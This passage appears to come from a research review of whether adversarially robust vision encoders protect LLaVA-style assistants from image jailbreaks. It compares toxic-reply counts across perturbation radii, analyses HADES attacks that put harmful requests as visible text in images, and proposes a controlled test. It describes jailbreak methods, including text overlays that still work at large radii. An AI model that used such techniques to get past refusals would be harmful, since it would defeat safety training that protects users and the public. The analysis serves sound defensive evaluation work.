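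The two AdvXL encoders do best. With AdvXL-G, the count of toxic replies stays below half of the original CLIP's at all three radii. But Malik and colleagues trained a separate LLaVA around each AdvXL encoder, and they give no counts for unaltered pictures, so AdvXL-G's assistant may write fewer toxic replies to these prompts whatever the image shows. Its counts at 16/255 and 64/255 are nearly identical, which would be consistent with the prompts alone producing about 140 toxic replies and the attack adding almost none. The same uncertainty affects FARE⁴. At 16/255, the attack would have added only 24 toxic replies if FARE⁴'s assistant wrote 250 without an attack, but 174 if it wrote 100.

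The 2026 study by Malik and colleagues reports an experiment of the same design and concludes that robust models greatly reduce toxic replies at all attack strengths, but it adds little independent evidence. Its counts for the original CLIP, FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ are the same as in *Robust-LLaVA*. The study defines its own encoder as AdvXLCLIP-L, which is smaller than AdvXL-H and trained differently, but every number in its row matches the earlier row for AdvXL-H. Two different encoders are unlikely to agree on every count at three radii, so someone probably reused the old row.

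The only new row is for an assistant that also had adversarial training in LLaVA's second stage. It wrote 196, 252 and 261 toxic replies at the three radii, between 10 and 21 fewer than the assistant in the row above. These differences are less than two percentage points, too small to establish a benefit even if both assistants use the same encoder.

### Harmful content in plain view

Robust encoders protect much less against images that show harmful content openly. Hossain and Imteaj tested HADES, an attack that moves the harmful part of a request from the text into the image and adds a related harmful picture. The full version also adds a perturbation. With Llama-2, the attack succeeded on 84.0% of requests about violence with the original CLIP, 74.5% with FARE⁴ and 64.1% with Sim-CLIP+⁴. With Vicuna, the rates were 96.0%, 77.0% and 72.3%. For toxic content, the rates ranged from 73% to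 76% with the robust encoders and from 82% to 92% with the original.

Most of the attack therefore still works. The lost part might have come from the perturbation, but the test can't show this because it used all the components together. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues ran a version without a perturbation on 600 requests about violence, privacy, finance and animals. The table shows its average success rate alongside each assistant's accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading.

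| Encoder in LLaVA | HADES success rate | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.4% | 44.1% |
| FARE⁴ | 55.9% | 33.4% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 55.8% | 24.9% |
| AdvXL-G | 48.1% | 24.3% |
| AdvXL-H | 45.4% | 25.1% |

These images contained no perturbations, so resistance to perturbations can't explain the reductions. A likelier explanation is that the robust encoders are worse at reading text in images. If LLaVA can't make out the words, it can't carry out the full request. Hossain and Imteaj count a jailbreak as failed if the assistant either refuses or gives an irrelevant answer, so a model that misreads the request can appear safer.

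Poor reading does not fully explain the results, because Sim-CLIP⁴ reads text about as badly as the AdvXL encoders but lets through more attacks. The AdvXL assistants were also trained separately, which may have changed how readily they refuse. AdvXLCLIP-H would be a good test because it reads almost as well as the original CLIP. If poor reading is the cause, it should let through about as many of these attacks as the original does. The apparent protection would then come from a reduced ability to read, which would also make the assistant misread ordinary text such as a receipt.

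### Limits of any defence in the encoder

FARE's problem with visible content follows from its objective, which trains the encoder to preserve CLIP's original embeddings. A picture of a page with a harmful instruction on it counts as an unaltered image, so the better the training works, the more faithfully the encoder preserves the instruction. TeCoA does not have this objective and may preserve less of the instruction, but only because it discards details that honest users also need.

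An encoder has no part in deciding whether to refuse a request. Neither TeCoA nor FARE trains on harmful requests, and neither loss distinguishes a dangerous picture from a harmless one. The language model learns to refuse from its own safety training. In Hossain and Imteaj's tests with the original CLIP and no defence, average toxicity at 16/255 was 20.8 with Llama-2 and 30.3 with Vicuna, even though the adversarial image was made on the Llama-2 version. Llama-2's much more extensive safety training may explain its lower toxicity, though it is also the larger model.

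At large radii, even the distinction between perturbations and visible content breaks down. Take any photograph x and any other picture t, and blend them in equal parts:

(x + t)/2 = x + (t − x)/2

Corresponding pixel values in the photograph x and the overlaid picture t differ by at most 255, so an equal blend of the two changes no value in x by more than 127.5. An attacker with a radius of 128/255 can therefore overlay any picture on the photograph at half strength, including a page of text. At 64/255, the overlay can be at quarter strength, and text is often still legible.

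An encoder that resisted every change of 128/255 would be useless, because it would have to give any two images the same embedding. The midpoint between two images is within 128/255 of both, so it would have to share an embedding with each. Any encoder that can tell images apart must therefore lose some protection at that radius, and FARE⁴'s failure there is no reason to reject it.

A limit on the perturbation radius is also somewhat artificial for jailbreaks. It makes sense when an attacker has to hide the change from another person, but a user who wants a harmful answer can upload any image. Robust encoders make attacks that use small perturbations harder, but the user can still try visible text in an image or a better-worded request with no image.

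### A test of what the encoder contributes

To measure the encoder's contribution, researchers would need to put the original CLIP, TeCoA⁴, FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ into the same assistant without retraining anything else. AdvXLCLIP-L needs an assistant of its own, so its results would have to be compared with that assistant's own baseline. Each encoder should face the same harmful requests with:

- an unaltered photograph
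- the photograph with random noise as large as the perturbation
- perturbed images made on the original CLIP
- perturbed images made on the encoder under test
- images that show the harmful part of the request as text

The experiment should measure how much compliance increases relative to the unaltered photograph. The random-noise control would show whether any increase comes from the attack or just from degrading the image. Comparing attack images generated using the original CLIP with those generated using the encoder being tested would test the explanation for FARE⁴'s conflicting results.

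Forty requests would be too few to compare encoders reliably. If models with two different encoders comply with 35% and 45% of requests, a test with separate samples needs about 370 requests per encoder to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same requests for all encoders would reduce that number. Researchers should also make at least ten adversarial images per condition, each from a different starting photograph, because a single image may be unusually strong or weak. People should check whether a sample of the replies helps with the requests, since a toxicity score doesn't measure this.

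The results also depend on which assistant is tested. LLaVA-1.5 complies with about a third of harmful requests without an attack, which leaves fewer refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. The image's effect would be easier to measure in a model with thorough safety training. The test should also include harmless requests that require reading or describing the picture, because an encoder could otherwise score well by capturing less of the image.
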